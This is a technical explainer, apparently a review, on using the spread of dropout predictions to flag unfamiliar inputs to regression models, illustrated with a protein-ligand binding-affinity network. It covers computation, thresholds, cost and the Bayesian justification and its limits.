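# Prediction stability under dropout as an out-of-distribution score for pretrained regression models

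## Unfamiliar inputs and regression models

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data. A trained model returns an answer for any input in the right format, even if its training data held nothing similar, and its errors tend to grow as inputs become less familiar. For regression models, which predict a continuous number such as the price of a house or the volume of a heart chamber, one detection method uses dropout. The user runs the trained model on the same input many times, each time with a different random selection of its internal units set to zero, and treats a wide spread among the predictions as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The method is easy to apply because it needs neither retraining nor a second model, but how well the spread tracks unfamiliarity varies a good deal between test sets.

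### Regression and confidence

A neural network is a chain of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to produce its activation. In a regression network, the last layer usually has a single unit, whose output is the prediction, $\hat{y} = f(x)$. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions on a set of example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are close to the recorded targets, usually measured by squared or absolute error.

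Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) point out in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* that a network trained to output only a target value captures no measure of uncertainty, so it gives its user no way to notice when an input is unlike the training data.

A classifier provides a confidence score with each prediction. Its last layer has one output per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that sum to one. If one photograph gets 0.97 for "cat" and another gets 0.52, the user can treat the second label with more suspicion. Class probabilities can be badly wrong, and networks do give confident answers on unfamiliar inputs, but the user at least has a number to inspect. A regression network that returns 6.3 for two different inputs provides no comparable score. Lu and Ishwaran (2025), in *General OOD Detection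 via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*, link this difference to the fact that most detection methods target classification, where the labels supply natural confidence scores, and far fewer deal with continuous outputs.

### A protein family missing from the training data

Drug discovery provides an example. Many drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a pocket on a protein. Chemists call the small molecule the ligand, the pair a protein-ligand complex, and the strength of their binding the binding affinity. GEMS is a neural network that predicts a complex's binding affinity, a single number, from its structure.

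Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, deliberately left whole protein families out of the data they used to train GEMS. They grouped the complexes in PDBbind, a database of 19,443 complexes with measured affinities, by pocket structure and removed seven families, including 469 complexes of HIV-1 protease and 475 of carbonic anhydrase. They also set aside a standard benchmark and removed training complexes that resembled it too closely. They then split the remaining complexes at random into 10,510 for training and 1,167 for validation.

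The validation complexes are in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same distribution as the training data, even though GEMS never trained on them. The 469 HIV proteases are out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different distribution. A shifted test set is a collection, like these proteases, built to differ from the training data in a known way.

Graber and colleagues checked the shift by comparing protein structures with a score that runs from 0 for very dissimilar folds to 1 for identical ones. They confirmed that the training data represented the held-out proteins poorly and the validation proteins well. The ligands had also shifted, though less, since new kinds of pocket tend to come with new kinds of ligand. But the ligands were not controlled directly, and some held-out pockets bind quite ordinary molecules. The OOD label therefore describes where an input came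 from, and individual inputs in an OOD set can look much more familiar than the label implies.

Shifted test sets in other fields can also include ordinary inputs. In one that Gustafsson and colleagues built, the model counts cells in microscope images. The training images contain 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200, so a test image with 100 cells belongs to the "shifted" set even though nothing about it is unusual. Another dataset in their collection separates training and test data more clearly. A model that estimates household wealth from satellite images is trained on one group of African countries and tested on a group that shares no countries with the first.

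### Dropout during training

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a large network fits chance patterns in a small training set and then does poorly on new data. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) omitted each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) with probability 0.5 each time they presented a training example. Because any of the other hidden units may be missing, each one has to be useful alongside many different combinations of them. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) describe each random selection of units as a "thinned" network sampled from the full one. A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ possible thinned networks, which all share one set of weights.

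The dropout rate $p$ is the probability that a unit is set to zero in one pass through the network. Zeroing units shrinks a layer's total output, so dropout rescales the surviving activations by $1/(1-p)$. For example, at a dropout rate of 0.6, a unit with activation 4 becomes $4/0.4 = 10$ in 40% of passes and 0 in the other 60%. The average over passes is still 4, but the variance is $4^2 \times p/(1-p) = 24$. GEMS uses a rate of 0.6 just before its final layers. Graber and colleagues chose that value because it gave the lowest and steadiest validation loss, which measures accuracy and not how well the model detects unfamiliar inputs.

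Srivastava and colleagues use $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, so their formulas have $1/p$ where the formula here has $1/(1-p)$. The rescaling can also happen after training instead of during it. Hinton and colleagues left the surviving units unscaled during training and halved their outgoing weights afterwards. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, treat the two ways of rescaling as having the same effect.

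The normal practice at prediction time is to switch dropout off and run the full network. Current software controls this with a mode setting, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that if a user forgets it, dropout keeps dropping units at random during testing. Hinton and colleagues give a reason for switching dropout off in regression networks with linear output units: the squared error of the full, rescaled network is always lower than the average squared error of the networks thinned by dropout. Suppose two thinned networks predict 5 and 7 for a complex whose true affinity is 6.5. Their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25, while their mean prediction, 6, has a squared error of 0.25. The difference of 1 is the variance of the two predictions. A dropout score leaves dropout on and uses this variance, which normal practice averages away, as its signal.

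### Data noise and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy or because knowledge of the right model is limited. The first kind of uncertainty is called data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a laboratory might measure the affinity of the same complex twice and get 6.1 and 6.5. No model can match both values, and adding other complexes to the training set does not reduce this scatter. The second kind is called epistemic uncertainty. If the training data contain no HIV proteases, many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well but disagree about HIV proteases. Adding some measured HIV protease complexes to the training set would resolve much of this disagreement.

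A regression network can estimate data noise if its designers give it a second output, so that it predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Gustafsson and colleagues note that a variance of this kind leaves out the uncertainty in the model's own parameters. A common way to include it is an ensemble: train $M$ networks separately and combine them. With $\hat{\mu}$ for the average of their means, the combined variance is

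$$\hat{\sigma}^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\big(\hat{\mu}(x)-\mu_i(x)\big)^2 + \sigma_i^2(x)\Big].$$

The squared difference measures how much the networks disagree, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise that each one estimates. Suppose three networks all estimate the noise as 0.25. If their means are 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, disagreement adds less than 0.01, for a total of about 0.26. If their means are 4, 6 and 8, it adds 2.67, for a total of 2.92.

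Of the two terms, disagreement is the more plausible signal of an unfamiliar input, because a noisy experiment raises $\sigma^2$ even for a thoroughly studied protein. Dropout approximates the ensemble with less compute by using thinned networks in place of separately trained ones. The quality of the approximation depends on how the network was trained, and the spread among thinned networks does not necessarily reflect epistemic uncertainty.

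### Detecting a shift and predicting an error

A score like this can be used for shift detection, which is judging whether an input comes from a different distribution, or for error prediction, which is judging whether the model will be badly wrong on it. People often don't say which they mean. Testing a score for shift detection requires only a record of which set each input came from, while testing it for error prediction requires the true targets. Error prediction is the use that matters for what Gustafsson and colleagues call selective prediction, where the model withholds its answer whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Withholding answers this way is useful only if high scores go with large errors.

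Prediction errors are often larger on unfamiliar inputs. Graber and colleagues found that GEMS's average error was larger on test sets that were less probable under a generative model (one that estimates how likely an input is). The correlation between median log-likelihood and mean absolute error was −0.88 across eight datasets, excluding the carbonic anhydrases, which the generative model wrongly rated as highly typical. This correlation describes whole datasets, and a model can still predict a single unfamiliar input accurately or a familiar one poorly.

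A model can predict an OOD input well. For example, a protein from a held-out family may have a new overall fold but a pocket that offers the ligand the same contacts as pockets common in the training data. If those contacts determine the affinity, GEMS may predict it accurately. Lu and Ishwaran describe the general case, in which the input distribution changes only in features that do not matter for the outcome, so the relationship the model learned still holds. They would count such an input as effectively ID and reserve the term "functionally OOD" for cases where the relationship itself has changed. If a detector flags this protein, it has correctly detected the shift, but a user who discards flagged predictions loses a good one.

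A model can also predict badly on an ID input. For example, two ligands may differ by one small chemical group and both bind to a protein with hundreds of complexes in the training data. If the second ligand's extra group collides with the wall of the pocket, it might weaken binding a thousandfold, which is three units on the logarithmic scale chemists normally use. A model trained on the first ligand will probably predict nearly the same affinity for the second and miss by about three units. The second ligand is still ID, and the thinned networks may well all give nearly the same wrong prediction.

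### AUROC

Most comparisons of shift detectors use the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. Suppose three ID complexes have dropout scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and three OOD complexes have 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. That makes nine pairs:

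| | ID 0.10 | ID 0.20 | ID 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OOD 0.30** | higher | higher | lower |
| **OOD 0.50** | higher | higher | higher |
| **OOD 0.60** | higher | higher | higher |

The OOD complex has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the alarm threshold falls from its highest value. Here the curve is a staircase, and the area under it is also 8/9.

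AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector that uses the standard deviation of the predictions has the same AUROC as one that uses their variance. Graber and colleagues prefer AUROC partly because it involves no choice of threshold and does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. Because it ignores how common they are, however, AUROC does not show what share of alarms would be false. In the example, a threshold that catches all three OOD complexes also flags one ID complex in three. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are OOD, that threshold raises 10 correct alarms and 330 false ones, and the AUROC is still 0.89.

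A score with no information about the shift has an AUROC of about 0.5. Graber and colleagues got 0.503 when they applied a dropout-based score to the validation complexes, where there was no shift to detect. A value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score lower than ID ones. On the carbonic anhydrases the AUROC was only 0.337, so in about two pairs out of three, the complex from the missing family scored lower than the one from the training distribution. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on that family to 0.663, but it would lower the AUROC on the HIV proteases from 0.859 to 0.141. A user who does not know in advance which kind of unfamiliar protein will turn up therefore cannot know whether high or low scores indicate OOD inputs.

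## How the dropout score is computed

The dropout score of an input is the variance of a network's predictions over several forward passes, each with a new random set of units dropped. If the network was also trained with dropout, as GEMS was, the procedure is called Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. The steps are the same for a network trained without dropout, but the variance then needs a different interpretation.

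### The procedure

To score an input $x$, the user does the following:

1. Put the whole network in evaluation mode, its normal setting for prediction, and then switch only the dropout layers back to training mode.
2. Run the network $T$ times on $x$ and record the predictions $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_T$.
3. Compute their mean, $\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat{y}_t$.
4. Compute their variance, $s^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - \bar{y})^2$. This is the score.
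5. Flag $x$ as OOD if $s^2$ exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.

Suppose four passes give 6.0, 6.4, 5.8 and 6.2. The mean is 6.1, the squared deviations add up to 0.20, and the variance is 0.20/3, or about 0.067. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, divide by $T-1$, as here, which makes the estimate correct on average for any $T$. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) divides by $T$, which would give 0.05 in this example and is slightly too low on average. The choice doesn't change the ranking of inputs as long as every input gets the same number of passes.

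Step 1 is easy to get wrong in networks with batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from its activations and divides the result by a standard deviation. In evaluation mode it uses averages stored during training, but in training mode it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. If the user puts the whole network in training mode, the prediction for one input therefore depends on the other inputs in its batch. A batch of only unfamiliar inputs is also normalised by its own statistics, which can remove part of the shift the score is meant to detect.

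This mistake appears in lightning-uq-box, an open-source library of uncertainty methods. In *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.mc_dropout* (2023), the function that activates dropout first puts the whole model in training mode. A later branch should return batch normalisation to evaluation mode, but an earlier condition already matches every type of layer, so the program apparently never reaches that branch. Setting the dropout rate to zero catches errors of this kind, because every pass should then reproduce the ordinary prediction exactly.

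A user can report the ordinary prediction, made with dropout off, and use the stochastic passes only for the score. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength*, trained networks to predict film ratings from 1 to 5. At a dropout rate of 0.1, single stochastic passes were less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.799 against 0.775 for the same networks with dropout off. As Hinton and colleagues' argument implies, this gap of 0.024 is close to the average dropout variance, which is about 0.022 when calculated from the reported standard deviations.

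### A closed form for dropout before a linear output

If the only dropout layer sits directly before a linear output unit, the variance has an exact formula and the user needs no repeated passes. Let $h_j$ be the activations in the layer before the output (the embedding), $w_j$ the output weights and $b$ a constant. One stochastic pass gives

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_j w_j h_j \frac{d_j}{1-p},$$

where $d_j$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Each $d_j$ has mean $1-p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Dividing by $1-p$ brings the mean to 1 and the variance to $p(1-p)/(1-p)^2 = p/(1-p)$. The network drops units independently, so the variances of the terms add up:

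$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (w_j h_j)^2.$$

*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) derives this result for any linear layer that follows dropout. As an example, take $p = 0.5$, so that the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 1, with weights $(1, -1, 2)$ and $b = 0$:

| | Activations | Weight × activation | Prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input A** | (2, 1, 0.5) | (2, −1, 1) | 2 | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 |
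| **Input B** | (4, 3, 0) | (4, −3, 0) | 1 | 16 + 9 + 0 = 25 |

Listing every case confirms the formula. Three units give eight equally likely thinned networks, whose predictions for input A are 0, 4, −2, 2, 2, 6, 0 and 4. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 6.

Input B has the smaller prediction but about four times the variance. Its two large contributions partly cancel in the prediction, but their squares add up in the variance. The formula doesn't measure distance from the training data, so whether it gives unfamiliar inputs higher scores depends entirely on the activations that the earlier layers produce for them.

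The formula no longer holds exactly if there are non-linear layers between the dropout and the output. Some methods approximate the variance by carrying a mean and a variance for each unit forward through the network. In *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) and *Single-shot Bayesian approximation for neural networks* (2023), a unit that enters a dropout layer with mean $E$ and variance $V$ leaves it with variance $V(1-p) + E^2p(1-p)$. Those papers don't rescale the surviving units. With the usual rescaling, the variance becomes $V/(1-p) + E^2p/(1-p)$, which reduces to the term in the closed form when $V = 0$.

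Units in later layers also vary together, because dropout removes inputs they share. *Favour* (2023) tracks this with a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ turns into $W\Sigma W^\top$. Non-linear activation functions generally require an approximation, so the computed variance can differ from the variance over many actual passes.

### Setting the threshold

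The user can set the threshold from ID data alone by computing scores for held-out ID inputs and taking their 95th percentile. About 5% of future ID inputs will then exceed the threshold and cause false alarms. For GEMS, about 58 of the 1,167 validation complexes would score above this threshold. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues, 2025) uses the 99th percentile for a classifier that recognises physical activities from phone sensors, which accepts false alarms on about 1% of ID inputs. The number of OOD inputs the threshold will catch depends on how far their scores lie above the ID scores, which the percentile does not measure.

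A percentile from a small sample is imprecise. The standard error of the false-alarm rate is about 0.6 percentage points with 1,167 held-out inputs and about 2.2 with 100. The held-out inputs must also be separate from the training data. *Model uncertainty based drift detection on CIFAR-10 and Wine-Quality datasets*, a guide to the open-source library Alibi Detect, warns that a model may be more confident on data it was trained on. A threshold computed from training inputs could therefore be too low and cause too many false alarms on ordinary new inputs.

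The dropout rate and the number of passes have to be the same when the user sets the threshold and applies it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all ID inputs have the same true variance and normally distributed predictions. With 100 passes, the 95th percentile of their scores is about 24% above that variance. If the user then scores new ID inputs with only 10 passes, the scores are noisier and exceed the threshold about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

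Alibi Detect uses dropout scores differently, to test whether a whole batch of inputs has shifted. Its example is a small network that predicts red wine quality, with a dropout rate of 0.5 and 100 passes per wine. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, found no significant difference between the scores of two held-out sets of red wines (p-value 0.23). For white wines the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and the model's mean squared error was also higher, 0.0146 against 0.0086. With 4,898 white wines, even a modest difference could give a tiny p-value. The test also does not show whether the white wines had larger spreads or just different ones, and it does not classify individual wines.

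### The number of passes

The score $s^2$ is an estimate of the variance over all possible sets of dropped units, and it changes from one run of the procedure to the next. Write $v$ for that true variance and $m_4$ for the average fourth power of a prediction's deviation from the mean. Pim and Pryer give the sampling variance of the score as

$$\mathrm{Var}(s^2) = \frac{1}{T}\left(m_4 - \frac{T-3}{T-1}v^2\right).$$

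If the predictions are roughly normal, $m_4 = 3v^2$ and the expression reduces to $2v^2/(T-1)$. The relative standard error of the score is then $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$. The table applies this formula to an ID input with a true variance of 0.20 and an OOD input with a true variance of 0.30.

| Passes | Relative standard error | Chance that the OOD input scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | about 72% |
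| 30 | 26% | about 86% |
| 100 | 14% | about 98% |

More passes only bring the score closer to the true variance $v$. If an OOD input has a lower $v$ than most ID inputs, extra passes make the wrong ranking more consistent.

The error is larger when a few passes land far from the rest. If $m_4$ is nine times $v^2$ instead of three times, the relative standard error at 100 passes is about 28%. Low dropout rates can cause this. Suppose a prediction depends mainly on one unit and the dropout rate is 0.1. Ten passes have a 35% chance of never dropping that unit, which leaves the estimated variance close to zero. At a rate of 0.5, the chance is about 0.1%.

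This may partly explain a result on the film ratings. Yu and colleagues trained the same network twice and measured the correlation between the two sets of dropout scores. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the correlation was 0.37 with 10 passes, 0.62 with 50 and 0.68 with 100. At a rate of 0.5, it was 0.62, 0.81 and 0.84. Both networks had the same design and task, so the disagreement that remains at 100 passes comes from sampling noise and randomness in training.

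Many users run about 100 passes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses 200 for a set of binary classifiers and reports that 50 or 500 made no significant difference to its results. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) tests a brain tumour classifier with 10 to 100 passes and treats the number as sufficient once the average uncertainty stops changing much. That criterion is too lenient for a variance score that has to rank individual inputs, because errors on different inputs largely cancel in an average. Over 1,000 inputs with similar variances, the average score at 10 passes is accurate to about 1.5%, while each individual score is off by about 47%. A better check is to score the held-out inputs twice, with independent passes, and see whether the two rankings agree.

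### The dropout rate and the choice of layers

The dropout rate is usually the one used in training. If dropout is applied only before a linear output layer, changing the rate at prediction time multiplies every input's variance by the same factor. Raising the rate $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases $p/(1-p)$ from 1/9 to 1, so every score becomes nine times larger, but the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. If non-linear layers follow the dropout, the order can change.

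Changing the rate during training has a different effect, because the weights adapt to it. With fixed weights, the closed form implies that raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.3 would roughly double the standard deviation of the predictions. Yu and colleagues trained film-rating networks separately for each rate, and the average standard deviation rose only from 0.146 to 0.161. These networks had dropout in several layers, so the closed form is only a rough guide, but training probably accounts for much of the gap between the predicted and observed increases. Training with dropout favours weights that keep the variance small, because the variance adds to the training error. The scores also agreed less between networks whose rates were further apart.

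*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* warns that a very low dropout rate may underestimate uncertainty and a very high one may harm the predictions. Nguyen and Nghiem (2026) say in *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System* that the rate needs careful tuning. Tuning for OOD detection is difficult because it requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, and a rate that works for one kind of shift may not work for another. Some methods choose a separate rate for each input.

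The location of the dropout layers also affects what the score measures. Dropout just before the output tests how much the prediction depends on individual features in the embedding. Dropout in earlier layers also changes how the network computes those features. Yu and colleagues apply dropout only to fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. They don't apply it to the convolutional layers of their image network or to the learned vectors that represent users and films.

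### Relative variance and models with several outputs

An input can get a large variance just because its predicted value is large. If $K$ units each contribute $\mu/K$ to a prediction $\mu$, the closed form gives a variance of $\frac{p}{1-p}\mu^2/K$. With 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, a prediction of 10 has a variance of 1 and a prediction of 20 has a variance of 4. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) similarly reports that the variance in a single-layer linear network grows with the square of the average target.

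Dividing the variance by the squared mean removes this effect, since both predictions then score 0.01. The ratio suits quantities with a natural zero, such as a price or a volume. It does not suit binding affinity on a logarithmic scale, because the zero depends on the unit of concentration. Switching from moles to nanomoles per litre shifts every value by 9 and changes every ratio. The ratio can also become very large when the mean is close to zero, even if the variance is small.

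A model with several outputs has one variance per output. The network in *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification* (Pim and Pryer, 2025) predicts the radiation dose at every point of a grid, with a separate variance for each point. These variances show where the predictions disagree, but an OOD score has to be a single number. Nguyen and Nghiem, whose network predicts the state of a building's heating and cooling system, average the squared distance between each predicted vector and the mean vector, which equals the sum of the separate variances.

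Suppose the network in the worked example has a second output with weights $(1, 1, 0)$. For input A its contributions are 2, 1 and 0, so its variance is 5 and the combined score is 6 + 5 = 11. An output measured in small units can dominate the sum. Measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million, so the user should first put all outputs on a common scale. The sum also ignores the covariance between outputs, which is 3 in this example, so it partly counts the same disagreement twice.

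### Cost

Computing the score takes $T$ forward passes per input, plus one more if the user also wants the ordinary prediction. The passes are independent, so a graphics processor can run many of them in parallel, which saves time but not computation. In Balditsyn and colleagues' activity-recognition system, scoring 10,000 inputs with 100 passes each took 380 seconds, or 38 milliseconds per input. Measuring the distance from each of the 10,000 inputs to the nearest cluster of training data took 2.8 seconds in total.

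Their system runs dropout last, and only on inputs that two other tests have not flagged. This saves little computation when most inputs are in-distribution (ID), because each of the other tests flags about 1% of ID inputs, so at least about 98% of them still go through all 100 passes.

When only late layers use dropout, the user can save much more computation. The layers before the first dropout layer produce the same activations in every pass, so they need to run only once. If they take up a share $c$ of the computation in a full pass, the total computation is equivalent to $c + T(1-c)$ full passes. With $c = 0.95$ and $T = 100$, that is 5.95 passes instead of 100. Some software, such as lightning-uq-box, still reruns the whole model every time. With dropout only before a linear output, the closed form needs one pass and a weighted sum of squares, and it has no sampling error.

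Yu and colleagues instead train a small second network to predict the dropout standard deviation from the main network's activations. They run 100 dropout passes on each training example to create the second network's targets, but a new input then needs only one pass through each network. For film-rating networks trained with dropout, the second network explained 85% of the variation in the scores at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 95% at a rate of 0.5. They trained and tested it on random halves of the same data, so these figures apply to ID inputs. An OOD input is outside the second network's training data too, so its estimate of the standard deviation may be wrong for the same reason as the main network's prediction.

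## What the spread of dropout predictions measures

A large dropout variance shows that a prediction depends heavily on which units are present. To treat it as a sign of an unfamiliar input, the user needs a further argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Training makes the thinned networks agree on familiar inputs.
2. Nothing makes them agree on other inputs.
3. Therefore, an input on which they disagree is probably unfamiliar.

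Training with dropout favours predictions that agree on the training data, because their variance adds to the training error. But training also has to limit the error of the mean prediction, so a network can keep a large variance on a familiar input if reducing it would make the mean prediction worse. The score then wrongly marks that input as out-of-distribution.

The claim that nothing makes the thinned networks agree outside the training data is more doubtful. They share one set of weights, so whatever they have in common on the training data may carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Even if nothing forces them to agree, they may still agree on some unfamiliar inputs, and a detector that relies on their disagreement will miss those inputs.

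Researchers have tried to justify the score in two ways. The Bayesian interpretation treats the thinned networks as samples from a distribution over plausible models, which would explain why they should disagree about unfamiliar inputs. The sensitivity interpretation relates the variance directly to prediction error, without assuming that the networks are such samples.

### Dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference

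In a Bayesian neural network, the weights $\omega$ have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The user starts with a prior $p(\omega)$, typically a normal distribution around zero. Conditioning on the training data $(X, Y)$ gives a posterior $p(\omega \mid X, Y)$, which assigns more probability to weights that fit the data. Networks drawn from the posterior should make similar predictions where the data determine the answer and different predictions where they don't, so the variance of the predictions measures epistemic uncertainty.

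Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusts $q$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to the posterior, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This is equivalent to minimising

$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y \mid X,\omega)\,d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big).$$

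The first term is small if weights drawn from $q$ fit the data, and the second is small if $q$ stays close to the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argue that dropout training approximately minimises this expression for one particular $q$. To draw the weights of layer $i$ from their $q$, one takes a fixed matrix $M_i$ and sets each column to zero with probability $p_i$. Zeroing a column has the same effect as dropping the unit that feeds it. (The matrix $M_i$ absorbs the usual rescaling by $1/(1-p_i)$.) They then estimate the integral with one random draw $\hat{\omega}_n$ per training example and approximate the KL term by a penalty on squared weights. If the data noise is normal with variance $1/\tau$, the objective becomes

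$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2}\big(y_n-\hat{y}(x_n,\hat{\omega}_n)\big)^2 + \sum_i \frac{(1-p_i)\,l^2}{2\tau N}\,\|M_i\|^2,$$

plus a similar penalty on the constants that each layer adds. Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and a larger $l$ means a prior that expects smaller weights. The formula uses $p_i$ for the probability of dropping a unit, whereas Gal and Ghahramani use it for the probability of keeping one.

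The first term is the squared error of a thinned network, and the second is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Anyone who trains a regression network with dropout and weight decay is therefore minimising this objective, whether or not they have Bayesian inference in mind. The variance of a new prediction under $q$ is $1/\tau$ plus the variance over stochastic passes. Because $1/\tau$ is the same for every input, omitting it from the dropout score doesn't change the ranking.

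If $q$ were close to the posterior, the score would measure epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani give some evidence that it behaves as epistemic uncertainty should. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and extended the predictions far past the training period. The spread grew with distance from the data in networks using the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, but levelled off in networks using tanh, which itself levels off at −1 and 1. They suggest this is because the two functions correspond to different priors. How strongly the spread responds to distance therefore depends on the activation function, which most users choose for accuracy.

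In a comparison with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten standard regression datasets, dropout gave the best test log-likelihood on all ten. A good log-likelihood requires a suitable variance as well as an accurate mean. But the test examples came from random splits, so the result concerns inputs similar to the training data.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout: Pitfalls and Fixes*, point out that the variational objective is ill-defined because dropout's $q$ is singular relative to the true posterior. Dropout gives positive probability to weights of exactly zero, while a posterior based on a normal prior gives zero probability to any exact value. The KL divergence is therefore infinite for every choice of $M_i$, so no choice brings $q$ closer to the posterior.

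Gal (2016), in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, describes a workaround that replaces each exact value with a very narrow normal distribution. The divergence is then finite but contains a constant that grows without limit as the distributions get narrower. The constant doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't affect training. The workaround makes the training objective usable, but it is only weak evidence that the resulting $q$ resembles the posterior.

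Many networks also use dropout only in their last few layers. The corresponding $q$ treats all earlier weights as known exactly, so the score leaves out uncertainty about how the network should compute its features.

### Duplicating the training data

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but the variance of dropout predictions may not fall if the dropout rate is fixed. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the whole training set leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged. This holds for any network architecture and loss function, as long as the dropout rate and the weight penalty stay fixed.

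Linear regression shows why. If dropout applies to the features $x_j$ of the model $\hat{y} = \sum_j w_j x_j$, the expected squared error over the training set is

$$\sum_n\Big(y_n-\sum_j w_j x_{nj}\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\sum_n x_{nj}^2.$$

The second term is the sum of the dropout variances and acts as a penalty on the weights. Including every example twice doubles both terms, so the same weights still minimise the total and every input keeps the same variance.

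Suppose a linear model has a single feature, equal to 1 in every example, with weight $w$. The targets average 10 and the dropout rate is 0.1. Apart from a constant for the noise, training minimises $(10-w)^2 + w^2/9$. The solution is $w = 9$, which gives the predictions a variance of $81/9 = 9$ under dropout. Their standard deviation is therefore 3, whether there are ten examples or ten million. If the targets averaged 0 instead, the weight and the variance would both be 0 for any number of examples. In this model, the variance depends on the average target and the dropout rate, but not on the amount of training data.

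Osband and colleagues concede that duplicated data are "somewhat contrived", but new examples from the same distribution have nearly the same effect because they also increase both terms in about the same proportion.

Weight decay changes the dropout variance but doesn't make it a better measure of uncertainty. *Deep Insights* solves the linear case exactly for a standard normal prior and a noise variance of 1. The prior's penalty stays fixed while the other terms grow with the data, so it matters most when data are scarce. In the one-feature example with $N$ training examples, the solution is $w = 9N/(N+1)$, and the dropout variance rises from 7.4 at $N = 10$ towards 9 as $N$ grows. The exact posterior variance under the same assumptions is $1/(N+1)$, which falls towards zero.

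The same solution applies to a toy model of binding affinity with one feature per protein family, equal to 1 for complexes from that family and 0 for all others. Suppose the affinities average 10 in both families that have training data:

| Family | Training examples | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 9.0 |
| **B** | 10 | 0.09 | 7.4 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

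The dropout variance ranks the families in exactly the wrong order. Family C, which the model has never seen, gets the lowest possible score because weight decay sets its weight to zero, so every stochastic pass predicts 0. Real networks share features between protein families, so a new family rarely has all its relevant weights at zero, and a complete reversal like this should be unusual. Still, the example satisfies every formal requirement of dropout training.

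Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a similar problem on a real dataset of 11,934 records about naval propulsion plants, each with 14 features. They started with five randomly chosen training examples, then retrained the model and added the record with the highest predictive variance, repeating this 50 times. If the variance indicates what a model has yet to learn, this should work better than adding records at random.

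For dropout networks with one hidden layer, selecting points by variance did much worse than selecting them at random, with a root-mean-square test error of 0.69 against 0.22. Foong and colleagues attribute the failure to variance that stayed high in clusters the procedure had already sampled heavily. With two to four hidden layers, the procedure did about as well as random selection. They ran the same test with a Gaussian process, which performs exact Bayesian inference for an infinitely wide version of the network. In the one-layer case, its error was 0.04 with variance-based selection and 0.12 with random selection, so the failure came from the dropout approximation rather than from selecting by variance.

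### Learning the dropout rate

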